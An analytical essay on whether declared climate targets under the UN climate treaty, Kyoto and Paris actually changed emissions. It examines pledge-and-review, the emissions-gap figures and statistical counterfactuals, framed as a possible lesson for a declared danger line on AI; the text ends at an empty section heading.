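# Did Declared Climate Targets Change Emissions, and Would a Declared Limit on AI Bind?

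## What was promised, and how a target is meant to work

Climate targets are public statements by governments, and more recently by companies, about how much global warming they will allow or how much greenhouse gas they will emit. Governments first set them jointly in the 1992 United Nations climate treaty, and then in the Kyoto Protocol (1997), the Copenhagen Accord (2009) and the Paris Agreement (2015). The best-known targets, limiting warming to 2°C or 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, come from the Copenhagen and Paris texts. Researchers still disagree about whether any of these declarations changed what countries, companies and investors did.

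Some people who worry about AI look to this record because they want a similar declaration. It would set a danger line, a stated threshold past which the loss of human control would count as unacceptable. Rival companies and governments would have to respect that line even though each stood to gain by pressing on. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran a laboratory game modelled on the climate talks and wrote that its results apply equally to other dangerous thresholds. Their examples were space debris, antibiotic resistance and fisheries, and did not include AI.

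### From "dangerous interference" to self-written pledges

The 1992 treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Article 2, in the UNFCCC secretariat's *Full Text of the Convention*, sets the objective of stabilizing greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system." Stabilization should happen soon enough for ecosystems to adapt, and without threatening food production or economic development. The article doesn't specify a temperature, a concentration of gases or a date.

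Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014), a history by a climate news site, traces the 2°C limit to the economist William Nordhaus, who remarked in the 1970s that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over several hundred thousand years. In 1990 researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed 2°C as a limit. They also warned that rapid and unpredictable damage might begin above 1°C, so the limit began as a judgment about tolerable risk. European environment ministers endorsed it in 1996.

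The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions directly and set no temperature goal. It set binding targets for 37 industrialized countries and the European Community. According to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*, these targets averaged 5% below 1990 levels over the five years from 2008 to 2012. Each country had a fixed allowance for the whole period and could buy more from others. Developing countries had no limits.

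Kyoto also had penalties, which UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism* describes. After experts reviewed its final emissions figures, a country over its allowance had 100 days to buy allowances to cover the excess. If it was still over, a ten-member enforcement branch would declare it in breach and deduct 1.3 times the remaining excess from its allowance for the next period. A country 20 million tonnes over would lose 26 million tonnes from its next allowance. A country in breach would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it could not sell allowances until the branch restored its right to do so.

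The design of those penalties suggests they were weak. A country that has used up its allowance has little to sell, so it loses little if it is banned from selling. The 30% surcharge falls due only in a later period, and a country can leave the treaty before then. Klaus Toepfer, then head of the UN Environment Programme, said the compliance system gave the protocol "teeth", as IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006) reported. But the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* argued that the enforcement branch could suspend a country from the trading system but had no power to coerce it.

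Canada left Kyoto. *Paris* (Keohane and Oppenheimer 2016), an assessment of the later agreement by a political scientist and a climate scientist at Princeton, lists Canada among the countries that ratified Kyoto and then failed "even to come close" to their commitments. The United States never ratified it. Keohane and Oppenheimer blame the negotiating process, in which diplomats set precise targets with little input from domestic politics. They also blame the exemption for developing countries, since China and India were fast becoming major emitters and China was selling goods to the countries that faced limits.

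Negotiators went to Copenhagen in 2009 hoping for a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover the United States and China, but left with a document of only a few pages. UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) recognizes "the scientific view" that the increase in global temperature should be below 2°C, without giving a baseline. Rich countries set a goal of mobilizing $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, and all sides called for a review by 2015 that would consider a limit of 1.5°C. The appendices for emissions targets are blank tables, and governments had until 31 January 2010 to submit their own entries. Because UN climate talks work by consensus, a handful of states, none of them a major emitter, could block the conference's final document, and 2°C became a formal UN goal only a year later, in Cancun.

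Those blank tables became the model for what followed. Milkoreit points out in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* that negotiators forcefully rejected self-written pledges in 2009 and then built the 2015 agreement on them. Milkoreit attributes part of this reversal to American domestic politics, which limited what any treaty could contain.

UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* aims to hold warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each country writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). It must submit a new one every five years, and each is to go further than the last. Experts review what countries report about their progress. Every five years from 2023, the parties also assess their collective progress, and the result is to inform the next round of pledges. The agreement requires its compliance committee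 to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Under this system, known as pledge and review, each party sets its own pledge and the others examine it, without penalties.

A country that misses its NDC owes no extra 30% and loses no trading rights. It does not even break the agreement, because the text only obliges it to take measures "with the aim of" meeting its pledge, as Keohane and Oppenheimer note. The agreement also commits countries never to lower their ambition, but *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, a study by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, says that peer pressure induces countries to honor this commitment and nobody enforces it.

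The Paris design increased participation by making it embarrassing for a government to have no pledge. Under Kyoto, the risk had been the embarrassment of missing a target. By mid-December 2015, governments had submitted 160 pledges, covering 187 countries and about 95% of world emissions. The pledges varied a great deal in quality. Keohane and Oppenheimer found the American pledge very specific and the Russian one neither specific nor ambitious.

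Pledge and review is still running in late 2026, but under strain. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January, and its exit from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya in November, ended without its main political text. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Governments also failed to agree on guidance about what an NDC should contain, report Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for an advocacy group that puts most of the blame on the EU. Around 80 countries at the conference still signed up to a new target of getting 35% of the energy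 they use from electricity by 2035.

### From a temperature to a power plant

When people argue about whether "the target" worked, they may be talking about any of four things:

- **A temperature goal** is a declared limit on global warming, such as 2°C. It belongs to everyone jointly, and no single country can meet or miss it.
- **An emissions target** is a level or cut of greenhouse gas emissions that a country or company says it will reach by a date. Most NDCs contain one.
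- **A policy** is what a government does about it: a carbon tax, a subsidy for wind power, a ban on new coal plants.
- **Actual emissions** are the tonnes that go into the air.

Temperature goals, emissions targets, policies and actual emissions can each change without the next one changing. Getting from a temperature goal to emissions targets requires converting degrees into tonnes and then dividing the tonnes among countries. The conversion is uncertain, since governments control emissions and only indirectly the temperature. Keohane and Oppenheimer say that the Paris negotiators did not grapple with the division. Nothing therefore ensures that the pledges add up to the goal, and so far they do not. Even if every country keeps its pledge, the world will probably warm another 1.2°C from today's level, according to a UN projection of October 2026 reported in Naharnet's *US is a big reason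 for world losing ground* (2026). The emissions gap is the difference between the emissions that pledges would produce and those that the temperature goal allows. There is often also an implementation gap, between what a country pledged and what its current policies would deliver. Actual emissions also depend on things other than policy. A recession lowers them, and so does a fall in the price of gas if power companies burn it in place of coal.

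A temperature goal in a treaty can affect a power plant only indirectly. Suppose a power company is considering a coal plant that would run for forty years. If the government has written its emissions target into law, a regulator can refuse the permit. If ministers approve the plant anyway, citizens may be able to sue to hold the state to its target. The bank may want a higher interest rate because it expects a carbon tax to reduce the plant's earnings in year fifteen. If the company's rivals believe the target and order thousands of wind turbines, turbines get cheaper and the coal plant looks like a worse investment.

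Cutting emissions costs money now, and governments also fear they may lose business to countries that don't make cuts. A pledge from a competitor reduces that fear if it is believable.

The goal gives these people a common reference point. An MIT explainer on the two temperature limits quotes a researcher who says that people can rally around concrete goals. Keohane and Oppenheimer expected most of the effect of Paris to come through domestic politics, as groups that already wanted action used the agreement to press their own governments. They compare it with human rights treaties, which nobody can enforce and states often violate, but which campaigners can still hold governments to. Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, similarly argued that because governments have tended to voice lofty aspirations and dodge the hard decisions, pledge and review would make a difference only if it mobilized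 pressure and gave people realistic grounds to expect stronger policy.

Much of this depends on people believing that the target will last, which makes it fragile. If the bank thinks the next government will drop the target, it lends on the old terms and the company builds its coal plant. Confidence in the target in turn depends on information, and Keohane and Oppenheimer warn that when outsiders cannot check what a government is doing, they should expect it to renege secretly and issue misleading statements.

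### What it takes for a declaration to bind

Here, a declaration binds an actor if it makes the actor accept a burden it would otherwise have avoided. In the legal sense, Kyoto's targets bound Canada until it withdrew, and the Paris Agreement is a binding treaty even though no country has to achieve its pledge. A promise can be legally binding without burdening anyone, and if voters take a promise seriously, it may place a heavy burden on a government even without legal force.

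Making states bear such costs is hard because no world government can compel them. Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that an agreement between states has to enforce itself, meaning that no member can gain by leaving or cheating, even without an outside authority to punish it. Trade agreements come close, because if one country breaks the rules, the others can withdraw the benefits it gets from them. But nobody can withhold a stable climate from a country that did nothing, so every government is tempted to free-ride, that is, to leave the cost of a shared benefit to others. Countries could still punish a free-rider with trade sanctions, but those also hurt importers and exporters in the country that imposes them.

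Whether a country met its target is a poor test of whether the target had any effect, because it doesn't show what the country would have emitted without the target. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and pledges to cut that to 70 million by 2030. In 2030 it emits 80 million, so it misses its target. But if it would have emitted 95 million without the pledge, the pledge cut annual emissions by 15 million tonnes, more than half of the 25 million needed. Suppose a second country also starts at 100 million, pledges to reach 90 million, and emits 85 million. It beats its target, but if it would have emitted 85 million anyway because cheap gas was replacing coal, the pledge had no effect.

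Whether the first country's pledge bound its government depends on how the country cut the 15 million tonnes. The pledge bound the government if it shut working coal plants early and paid to do so. If the pledge only prompted officials to look at wind power, and wind turned out to save money, the pledge changed emissions without binding anyone.

The figures of 95 and 85 million in the example are counterfactuals, meaning they describe what would have happened without the target. Sceptics of international law had long worried that counting compliance overstates what law achieves, and the second country shows why. In *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, the legal scholar Timothy Meyer (2014) argued that for treaties in general the count can also understate what law achieves, partly because states often break a rule as a move in a continuing negotiation.

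Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. One method is to ask people who are likely to know. The OECD study collected 70 responses from government officials in 64 countries and 178 from outside experts, asking them to imagine a world without the Paris Agreement. The officials' average agreement that cutting emissions was a national priority was about 66% for 2015 and 84% for 2024. For the imagined world, it stayed between 50% and 60%. This is weak evidence about emissions because the question was about priorities, and many respondents design climate policy for a living, which gives them knowledge but also a stake in the answer.

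Because no one can observe what emissions would have been without the targets, the same thirty-odd years of history fit three different readings. The first is that governments announced limits and then did roughly what they would have done anyway. The second is that emissions would have been higher without the targets, even though the world is missing its goals. The third is that the targets didn't matter, because cheaper technology and the pattern of economic growth determined how much countries emitted.

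## The case that the targets were mostly talk

The sceptical case rests on four claims. Emissions kept rising after governments promised to curb them. The pledges, added together, fall well short of the temperature goal, and current policies fall short of the pledges. A government that files its pledge late, misses it or abandons it faces no penalty. Sceptics conclude that pledges so easy to make and break give nobody a reason to change plans, and that governments would have emitted about as much without them.

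### Emissions kept rising

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which has published an *Emissions Gap Report* every year since 2010, estimates that greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. This total counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. It is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, according to an extract from the October 2026 edition reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair (2026). The margin of error is 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so UNEP won't say whether emissions rose or fell. Land-use emissions fell by about half a billion tonnes, partly because wildfires burned less than in 2024, an exceptional year. Fossil fuel emissions grew by between 0.4% and 1.1%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

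Emissions growth has slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. A sceptic can accept this and still point out that the world now emits over 50% more than it did in 1990. Governments set out in 1992 to stabilize greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, which requires large cuts in emissions.

Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion, four times as much. But many of the 124 had never promised to emit less. India, for instance, pledged to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output, which can fall while total emissions rise. So rising emissions do not prove that these governments broke their word, and may only show that they promised little.

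### How UNEP computes the gap

UNEP first adds up what the world would emit in a given year, currently 2030 or 2035, if every government kept its pledge. It calculates two totals because many poorer countries file both an unconditional pledge, which they will meet unaided, and a tougher conditional one, which depends on foreign money. It then takes from climate modellers an emissions path that would hold warming to a chosen level with a chosen probability, usually 66%, and subtracts that path's emissions for the same year from each pledged total. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, a Carbon Brief article on the 2025 edition, report that unconditional pledges would leave emissions in 2030 12 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 20 billion tonnes above the 1.5°C path.

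To convert pledges into temperatures, the analysts run the emissions through a simple climate model called FaIR. The pledges stop in 2035, so the analysts assume that governments carry on with similar effort for the rest of the century. When UNEP said in 2025 that current policies would lead to 2.8°C, it meant a 66% chance of staying below that temperature, so the headline figure was not a best guess and left a one-in-three chance of more warming.

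In the 2026 edition, UNEP estimates that the new pledges would cut emissions to 11–15% below 2025 levels by 2035 if governments carried them out in full. Staying below 2°C would take a cut of 24%, and returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century would take 45%. Even if governments also met their conditional pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion tonnes above the 1.5°C path. The larger gap is more than a quarter of current global emissions. The world would warm by 2.6°C with the pledges and 2.8°C with current policies alone, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

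Six days later the UN's climate secretariat published its own estimate, covering 154 countries. It found that their pledges would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, or 9% if countries also meet their conditional targets, while limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of roughly 60% (Muser Press, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, 2026). The secretariat's figure is lower partly because it measures the cut from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025, so the same level in 2035 is a smaller cut.

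Each pledge is meant to go further than the last, but the International Energy Agency found in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* that the new pledges imply no faster annual cuts than the old ones for 2030. A pledge can promise a larger total cut without a faster pace if its target date is later. For example, a country that promised in 2020 to cut emissions 20% by 2030, and now promises to cut them 30% by 2035 from the same starting point, is still promising to cut two percentage points a year.

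### Why the numbers moved between 2025 and 2026

UNEP's pledge figure had been lower a year earlier, at 2.3°C with the conditional pledges and 2.5°C without them. The 2024 edition had put the range at 2.6–2.8°C. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), two-thirds of the 0.3°C improvement came from new pledges and updated policy projections, and the rest came from changes in method. UNEP also still counted the American pledge, since the US withdrawal would take effect only in January 2026, and it warned that removing that pledge would cancel another 0.1°C. That leaves a net gain of about 0.1°C from a year of new pledges and policies worldwide.

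The US exit therefore explains about 0.1°C of the rise to 2.6°C, which is all of the rise from 2.5°C but only a third of the rise from 2.3°C. Climate Action Tracker, a separate research group that tracks governments' climate policies, put the effect of removing the American targets slightly lower, at 0.06–0.07°C, in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Its projection for current policies rose this year from 2.6°C to 2.7°C, which it attributes mostly to updated data and refined projections. Year-to-year shifts of a tenth of a degree are too close to the noise to be much evidence either way.

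UNEP also changed the benchmark, and this makes the two editions hard to compare.

| UNEP's estimate | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Warming if governments keep their pledges | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
| Warming under current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Warming if governments also meet every net-zero target | 1.9°C | 2.1°C |
| Cut by 2035 if governments keep their pledges | 12–15% below 2019 | 11–15% below 2025 |
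| Cut by 2035 on the 1.5°C path | 55% below 2019 | 45% below 2025 |
| Peak warming on the 1.5°C path | about 1.6°C | 1.7–1.8°C |

(A net-zero target is a date by which a country will remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits.)

In 2025 UNEP was still measuring the 1.5°C gap against a path on which emissions started falling in 2020. That decline didn't happen, and in 2026 UNEP concluded that the world had lost its chance of staying within 0.1°C of the limit. The new benchmark is the path with the lowest overshoot still available, on which steep cuts start in 2025, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, and temperatures have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The change of benchmark reduces the 2035 gap from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion.

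Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, wrote in a thread on its findings that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress (Rogelj 2026). The gap shrank because the new benchmark path permits more emissions in 2035. That path accepts a higher peak temperature and relies on people later in the century to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, which UNEP isn't sure they can do. It also requires faster cuts. Emissions would have to fall by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0% a year to 2030 if the world had started in 2019.

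UNEP was open about the change and published the old gap beside the new one. But a sceptic will notice that governments did not have to answer for missing the path to the goal, and that analysts had to draw a new one. The new path will also soon be out of date, because every five years at current emissions adds around 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raises peak warming by about 0.1°C.

### Pledges that ask for little, and pledges that governments are missing

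Current policies are not enough to meet even the pledges for 2030. Tandon and Keating report that in 2025 the implementation gap for 2030 was 5 billion tonnes for unconditional pledges and 7 billion when conditional pledges are included. The American withdrawal lowers both figures by about 2 billion tonnes, because UNEP no longer compares American policies with a pledge, but it widens the emissions gap by the same amount. A country can therefore narrow the implementation gap by withdrawing its pledge, without cutting its emissions.

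In 2025, nine members of the G20 group of large economies were off track or uncertain to meet their targets, according to *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”*, a summary by the campaign group Japan Beyond Coal. Britain and Canada are among the countries likely to fall short. Turkey and Russia are likely to do better than they promised, but Rogelj observes that countries on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than they were heading for anyway.

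This is the most useful evidence in the record for the sceptic, because it covers both the governments that beat their targets and those that missed them. On the sceptic's reading, a government that beat its target didn't have to do anything extra to meet it, while one that missed kept to its own plans and put up with the embarrassment.

The Climate Action Tracker's projections also suggest that near-term targets add little to current policies. The group expects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if every government meets its 2030 and 2035 targets, a difference of 0.1°C. Where a country's target would allow more emissions than its policies will produce, the group uses the policy figure, so weak targets don't distort the comparison. Adding the long-term targets lowers the projection to 2.1°C, so most of the possible improvement depends on mid-century promises that later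 governments will have to keep. Some of today's governments, including those of the United States, Canada and New Zealand, are rolling back the policies they have.

The correction makes the sceptic's case look slightly stronger than it is. If a government passed a policy because of an earlier pledge, the Tracker counts the benefit under "policies", and the pledge looks redundant. A small difference between targets and policies could mean that governments pledge only what they already plan to do, or that they turned their older pledges into policy.

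### Late, missing and abandoned pledges

Governments had until February 2025 to file their pledges for 2035. Carbon Brief found that 95% of countries missed the deadline. By the end of September, 64 parties had filed, covering about 30% of world emissions, according to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). The secretariat said it couldn't draw wide global conclusions from so few. UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers NDC synthesis report update* shows that 49 more parties filed in the next six weeks, as that year's climate summit approached, which raised coverage to 69%. By 18 November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, 167 parties had filed and more than two dozen still had not.

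That rush before the summit is slight evidence against the sceptic. Governments seem to dislike arriving without a target, and the designers of the Paris Agreement hoped to use that reluctance. But it got them to file a document, not necessarily to promise larger cuts. By September 2025 only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1% of world emissions, had updated their targets for 2030, and no member of the G20 had strengthened its own.

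In 2015 the United States pledged to cut its emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025, but it had cut them by only roughly a fifth when that year ended. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the second in six years, took effect less than a month later. Neither the missed target nor the withdrawal carried a penalty. The withdrawal also ended the US commitments of April 2021 and December 2024, which the IEA now leaves out of its totals.

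Governments had a chance to respond to all this at the Antalya summit, COP31, in November. The conference presidency's draft of the main political text, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), proposed that they express "deep concern" about passing 1.5°C, commend the parties that had filed and urge the rest to do so "as soon as possible". It also proposed that they acknowledge the Paris Agreement "is working", on the grounds that expected warming had fallen from above 4°C on some projections to about 2.6°C. This wording was mild and would have imposed no burden on them, but governments still could not agree on a main text.

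It is harder to say how much the collapse supports this case. Under the consensus rule, talks can break down even when most governments want a deal, and those that rejected the final draft did so because it was too weak on fossil fuels. They would have had little reason to hold out for a better declaration if they thought declarations were only talk. Still, a system whose members cannot agree on the wording of a declaration is poorly placed to make them accept the burden of acting on it.

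### What a gap can and cannot show

The main reply to the sceptic is that a gap measures how far the world is from a goal, not how far it would be if the goal had never been set. The size of the gap also depends on the goal chosen. With the same pledges and the same emissions, UNEP gets a gap of 6 billion tonnes for 2°C and 16 billion for 1.5°C. If governments had declared a limit of 2.6°C in Paris in 2015, their present pledges would leave no gap, but the planet would be no cooler. An ambitious goal could leave a large gap whether it lowered emissions somewhat or everyone ignored it.

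A large gap is not surprising, given the size of the job. Anne Olhoff, the chief scientific editor of the 2025 edition, called it "a monstrous task" and thought it naive to expect the world economy to change overnight, as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*.

In the extract that Desdemona Despair reposted, UNEP also says there is evidence that climate policies "have real effects on reducing emissions", and that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. So the claim that governments did nothing of consequence is wrong. But a sceptic about targets can accept this evidence, because it links emissions to policies rather than to targets. Governments subsidize wind farms to clean up city air, to depend less on imported gas or to win orders for their factories, and they might have done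 so without any treaty. UNEP did credit the Paris Agreement with a "pivotal" role in its 2025 edition, but it is a UN agency judging a UN treaty, and its praise is not an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement.

Some of what governments do fits poorly with the sceptical case. If missing a pledge had no consequences, governments could promise a great deal and enjoy a few days of applause, yet many promise less than they expect to do. They probably think failure would bring criticism from other countries, trouble with voters or a lawsuit at home. The American government chose to leave the agreement rather than stay and miss its targets, which also suggests that pledges have some consequences. But this doesn't show that the targets reduced emissions, because a government that fears missing a target can set an easier one instead of cutting emissions further.

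The sceptic therefore has strong evidence that the pledges were weak and carried no penalties, but much weaker evidence that the targets made little difference. Showing that would require evidence that emissions would have followed much the same course without the targets. Measuring how far the pledges fell short of a benchmark cannot provide it.

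## The case that the targets changed the course of emissions

Defenders of the Paris Agreement accept most of the sceptic's figures. They agree that governments are missing the temperature goal and that world emissions have not yet clearly fallen, but they argue that the agreement moved the world onto a better path than the one it was on in 2015. Climate Action Tracker wrote in 2025 that "Our analysis shows the Paris Agreement works", and credited it with national reforms that would probably not have happened otherwise. Adrian Raftery, a statistician, said in a University of Washington announcement that efforts in response to Paris "did change the course of things", but that economic growth had cancelled their effect.

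### Projected warming has fallen since 2015

Shortly before the Paris conference, Climate Action Tracker estimated that the policies governments then had in place would lead to 3.6°C of warming by 2100. Its estimate had fallen to 2.7°C by 2021 and is 2.7°C again in November 2026, according to its *Historical Progress*. These are middle estimates, with even odds of more warming or less. The 0.9°C drop is large because it reduces the projected warming above the 1.5°C limit from 2.1°C in 2015 to 1.2°C now.

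Targets for later in the century have also spread. The Paris Agreement aims for net-zero emissions worldwide in the second half of the century, and Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Pathways* counts net-zero targets announced in 113 countries. If governments met all of them, the Tracker's warming estimate would drop to 1.9°C. The agreement probably deserves some credit for these targets, since the countries individually adopted the same kind of target they had agreed on jointly. But the 1.9°C figure assumes that governments keep these distant promises, whereas the fall from 3.6°C to 2.7°C reflects policies already in place.

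The Tracker's evidence that Paris caused that fall consists mostly of examples. Chile wrote a coal phase-out into its latest NDC, Ethiopia banned imports of petrol and diesel vehicles, and India reached 50% non-fossil generating capacity ahead of schedule. The Tracker does not show that any of these governments would have acted differently without the agreement. India may have hit its target early because of the agreement, because solar power got cheap, or because the target was easy.

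Some of the fall may also come from changes in the Tracker's methods. The group keeps refining them and cautions that it cannot attribute the whole change to better targets or real-world action. A brief dip to 2.6°C in 2025, for instance, came largely from a new way of extending China's emissions to 2100. Research groups' estimates of warming under current policies ranged from 2.4°C to 2.9°C in late 2025 (Skeptical Science, 2025), a spread more than half as large as the improvement the Tracker has recorded since 2015. *Rhodium Climate Outlook*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, also finds that the outlook has improved a lot, but attributes this to both policy and technology.

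The timing is also a problem for the agreement's defenders, because nearly all the improvement came in the first five or six years. Governments have since filed two more rounds of pledges, and the projection has hardly moved. The Tracker points to the pandemic, wars and the rise of parties that reject climate action, and argues that growth in clean technology and continued fossil fuel expansion are now cancelling each other out. This explanation may well be right, but if outside events could stall progress after 2020, they could also have helped it before 2020, in which case the agreement deserves less credit for the early gains.

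The improvement also began before the Paris agreement. When China, the United States and the EU announced plans for the years after 2020, the Tracker lowered its projection of warming under governments' pledges to 2.9–3.1°C. This was the first discernible fall since 2009, according to NewClimate Institute's *Climate Action Tracker update*. Governments made these announcements while preparing for the Paris conference, so a defender of the targets can fairly count them as an early effect of the negotiations. However, a comparison that starts in December 2015 leaves them out.

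### A forecast from pre-Paris data

Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025), in *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*, made a statistical forecast from data up to 2015 and compared it with what had happened by 2024.

Their method treats a country's carbon dioxide emissions as the product of its population, its economic output per person, and its carbon intensity, which is the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of output. A country of 10 million people who each produce $20,000 a year, at 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar, emits 60 million tonnes. Raftery regards carbon intensity as the only one of the three that governments can realistically change through climate policy, because population changes slowly and voters dislike lower growth.

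The researchers used yearly data from 1960 onwards for 157 countries, home to more than 99% of the world's people. They used the UN's own forecasting model for population. They assumed that the United States leads in output per person and that other countries tend to catch up at their own speeds. They modelled each country's carbon intensity as a steady percentage trend with temporary departures that fade. The model is "hierarchical", so the estimate for one country also draws on patterns in the others, which helps when a country's own data are sparse, as the Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?* explains. The researchers simulated 1,000 possible futures and converted total emissions into warming at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a wide margin of error.

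Between 2015 and 2024 the world's carbon intensity fell by 25%, or 3.1% a year, compared with 1.1% a year from 1960 to 2015. The first round of Paris pledges implied a fall of 4.1% a year, so governments as a group came closer to their promises than the long-run record would have suggested.

Emissions still rose by 5.6%, because the 41% growth in world output outweighed the 25% fall in carbon intensity (1.41 × 0.75 ≈ 1.06). If governments had been on course for their first pledges, emissions would have fallen by 7%.

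Jiang and colleagues then ran the model again with the nine extra years of data. The chance of warming above 3°C by 2100 dropped from 26% to 9%, but expected warming fell only from 2.6°C to 2.4°C, and the chance of staying below 2°C went from 18% to 17%. Expected warming fell so little because it depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, and most of the extra cuts now in the forecast come late in the century, when they have less time to reduce that total. The new data also narrowed the range that the researchers consider very likely from 1.6–3.9°C to 1.7–3.2°C, so very high warming became less likely without low warming becoming more likely.

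The university's announcement gives a more optimistic figure, with the chance of staying below 2°C rising from 5% to 17%. The 5% comes from the group's earlier work, which used older climate models. Applying the same methods to both periods shows no improvement.

The Tracker's estimate of the improvement, 0.9°C, is also much larger than the 0.2°C that Jiang and colleagues found, mainly because the two groups disagree about how much warming the world was heading for in 2015. The Tracker put it at 3.6°C, while Jiang and colleagues, looking back, put it at 2.6°C. The Tracker estimates where existing policies would lead, whereas Jiang and colleagues extend past trends. Carbon intensity had been falling for decades, so their model probably already included some of what the Tracker counts as progress since Paris. How much good the agreement did therefore depends a great deal on how much warming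 the world was heading for before it.

Results for single countries look better for the defenders. American emissions fell by 10%, against a median forecast of a 2% rise, and American carbon intensity fell by 32%, against a forecast of 18%. China's carbon intensity fell by 37%, against a forecast of 25%. That was slightly more than the 36% the country had pledged, although its total emissions grew by 18%. German emissions fell by 28%, against a forecast of 2%.

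Jiang and colleagues take the American result as a sign that measures adopted in response to Paris had an effect. This is weak evidence, because the American and Chinese results both lie within the range that was very likely under the model, and the United States spent part of the period outside the agreement. Germany's first pledge called for a cut of only 9% over these years, by the researchers' estimate, so something else must explain much of its actual cut, which was three times as large.

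The study also estimates that if every country met its first pledge and kept cutting emissions at the same rate after 2030, the chance of keeping warming below 2°C would double to 34%. With the tougher second round of pledges, it would be 53%. But the researchers put the chance of meeting those second pledges at 22% for Germany, 8% for China and zero for Japan.

### How much difference the faster decline makes

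Suppose the Paris Agreement caused all of the change in the annual decline in carbon intensity, from 1.1% to 3.1%, and output would have grown by the same 41% without it. We can then calculate how much lower emissions are as a result, because emissions equal output times carbon intensity.

Nine years of decline at 1.1% a year leave carbon intensity at 0.989⁹, or about 0.905 of its starting level, while nine years at 3.1% leave it at 0.969⁹, or about 0.753. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.83, so emissions in 2024 were about 17% lower than they would have been on the old trend. The table sets 2015 emissions at 100 and applies the same calculation to the other rates in the study.

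| Yearly fall in carbon intensity, 2015–2024 | Emissions in 2024 (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1.1% (the average for 1960–2015) | 128 |
| 2.4% (the median forecast from data up to 2015) | 113 |
| 3.1% (what happened) | 106 |
| 4.1% (what the first pledges implied) | 97 |

A 17% cut would be a big achievement for a treaty with no penalties, but the figure is best read as an upper limit. It includes the effects of anything besides the Paris Agreement that lowered carbon intensity after 2015, such as cheaper solar panels or a shift towards industries that use less energy.

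The old average may also be the wrong baseline. Using only data up to 2015, the model's median forecast was that carbon intensity would fall 2.4% a year, more than twice the long-run average. Emissions in 2024 were about 6% lower than that forecast implied, compared with 17% lower than the old average implied. Even the 6% could be chance, because the actual fall in carbon intensity, 25% in total, was within the model's very likely range of 8% to 27%. The old average would have produced a fall of just under 10%, near the bottom of that range, so it already looked unlikely to continue before anyone signed the agreement.

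Total emissions are even weaker evidence for the defenders. The median forecast, which ignored the Paris agreement, was a rise of 5.3%, and the actual rise was 5.6%. The forecast was this close partly by luck, because carbon intensity fell faster than expected while output grew faster, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Defenders can reasonably say that an economic boom was not the agreement's fault. But their case then rests entirely on the carbon intensity figures, which are within the range of what might have happened without the agreement.

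In the university's announcement, Raftery said that Paris "did work" in reducing carbon intensity. He was more careful in *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, a post about the study, where he wrote that the researchers cannot be sure the agreement caused the improvement, only that the data are consistent with that. This seems right, because a comparison of the years before and after 2015 includes the effect of everything that changed around that time and does not show what would have happened without the agreement.

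The 17% could be too low for two reasons. First, carbon intensity might have fallen more slowly than 1.1% a year without Paris, perhaps because governments gave up on climate policy after another failed summit. In that case, the agreement had a larger effect than the calculation shows. Second, Kyoto and the Copenhagen pledges came before 2015, so any effect they had is already in the baseline. The calculation estimates only what Paris added and would miss some of the combined effect of three decades of climate targets.

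### What officials and experts think would have happened

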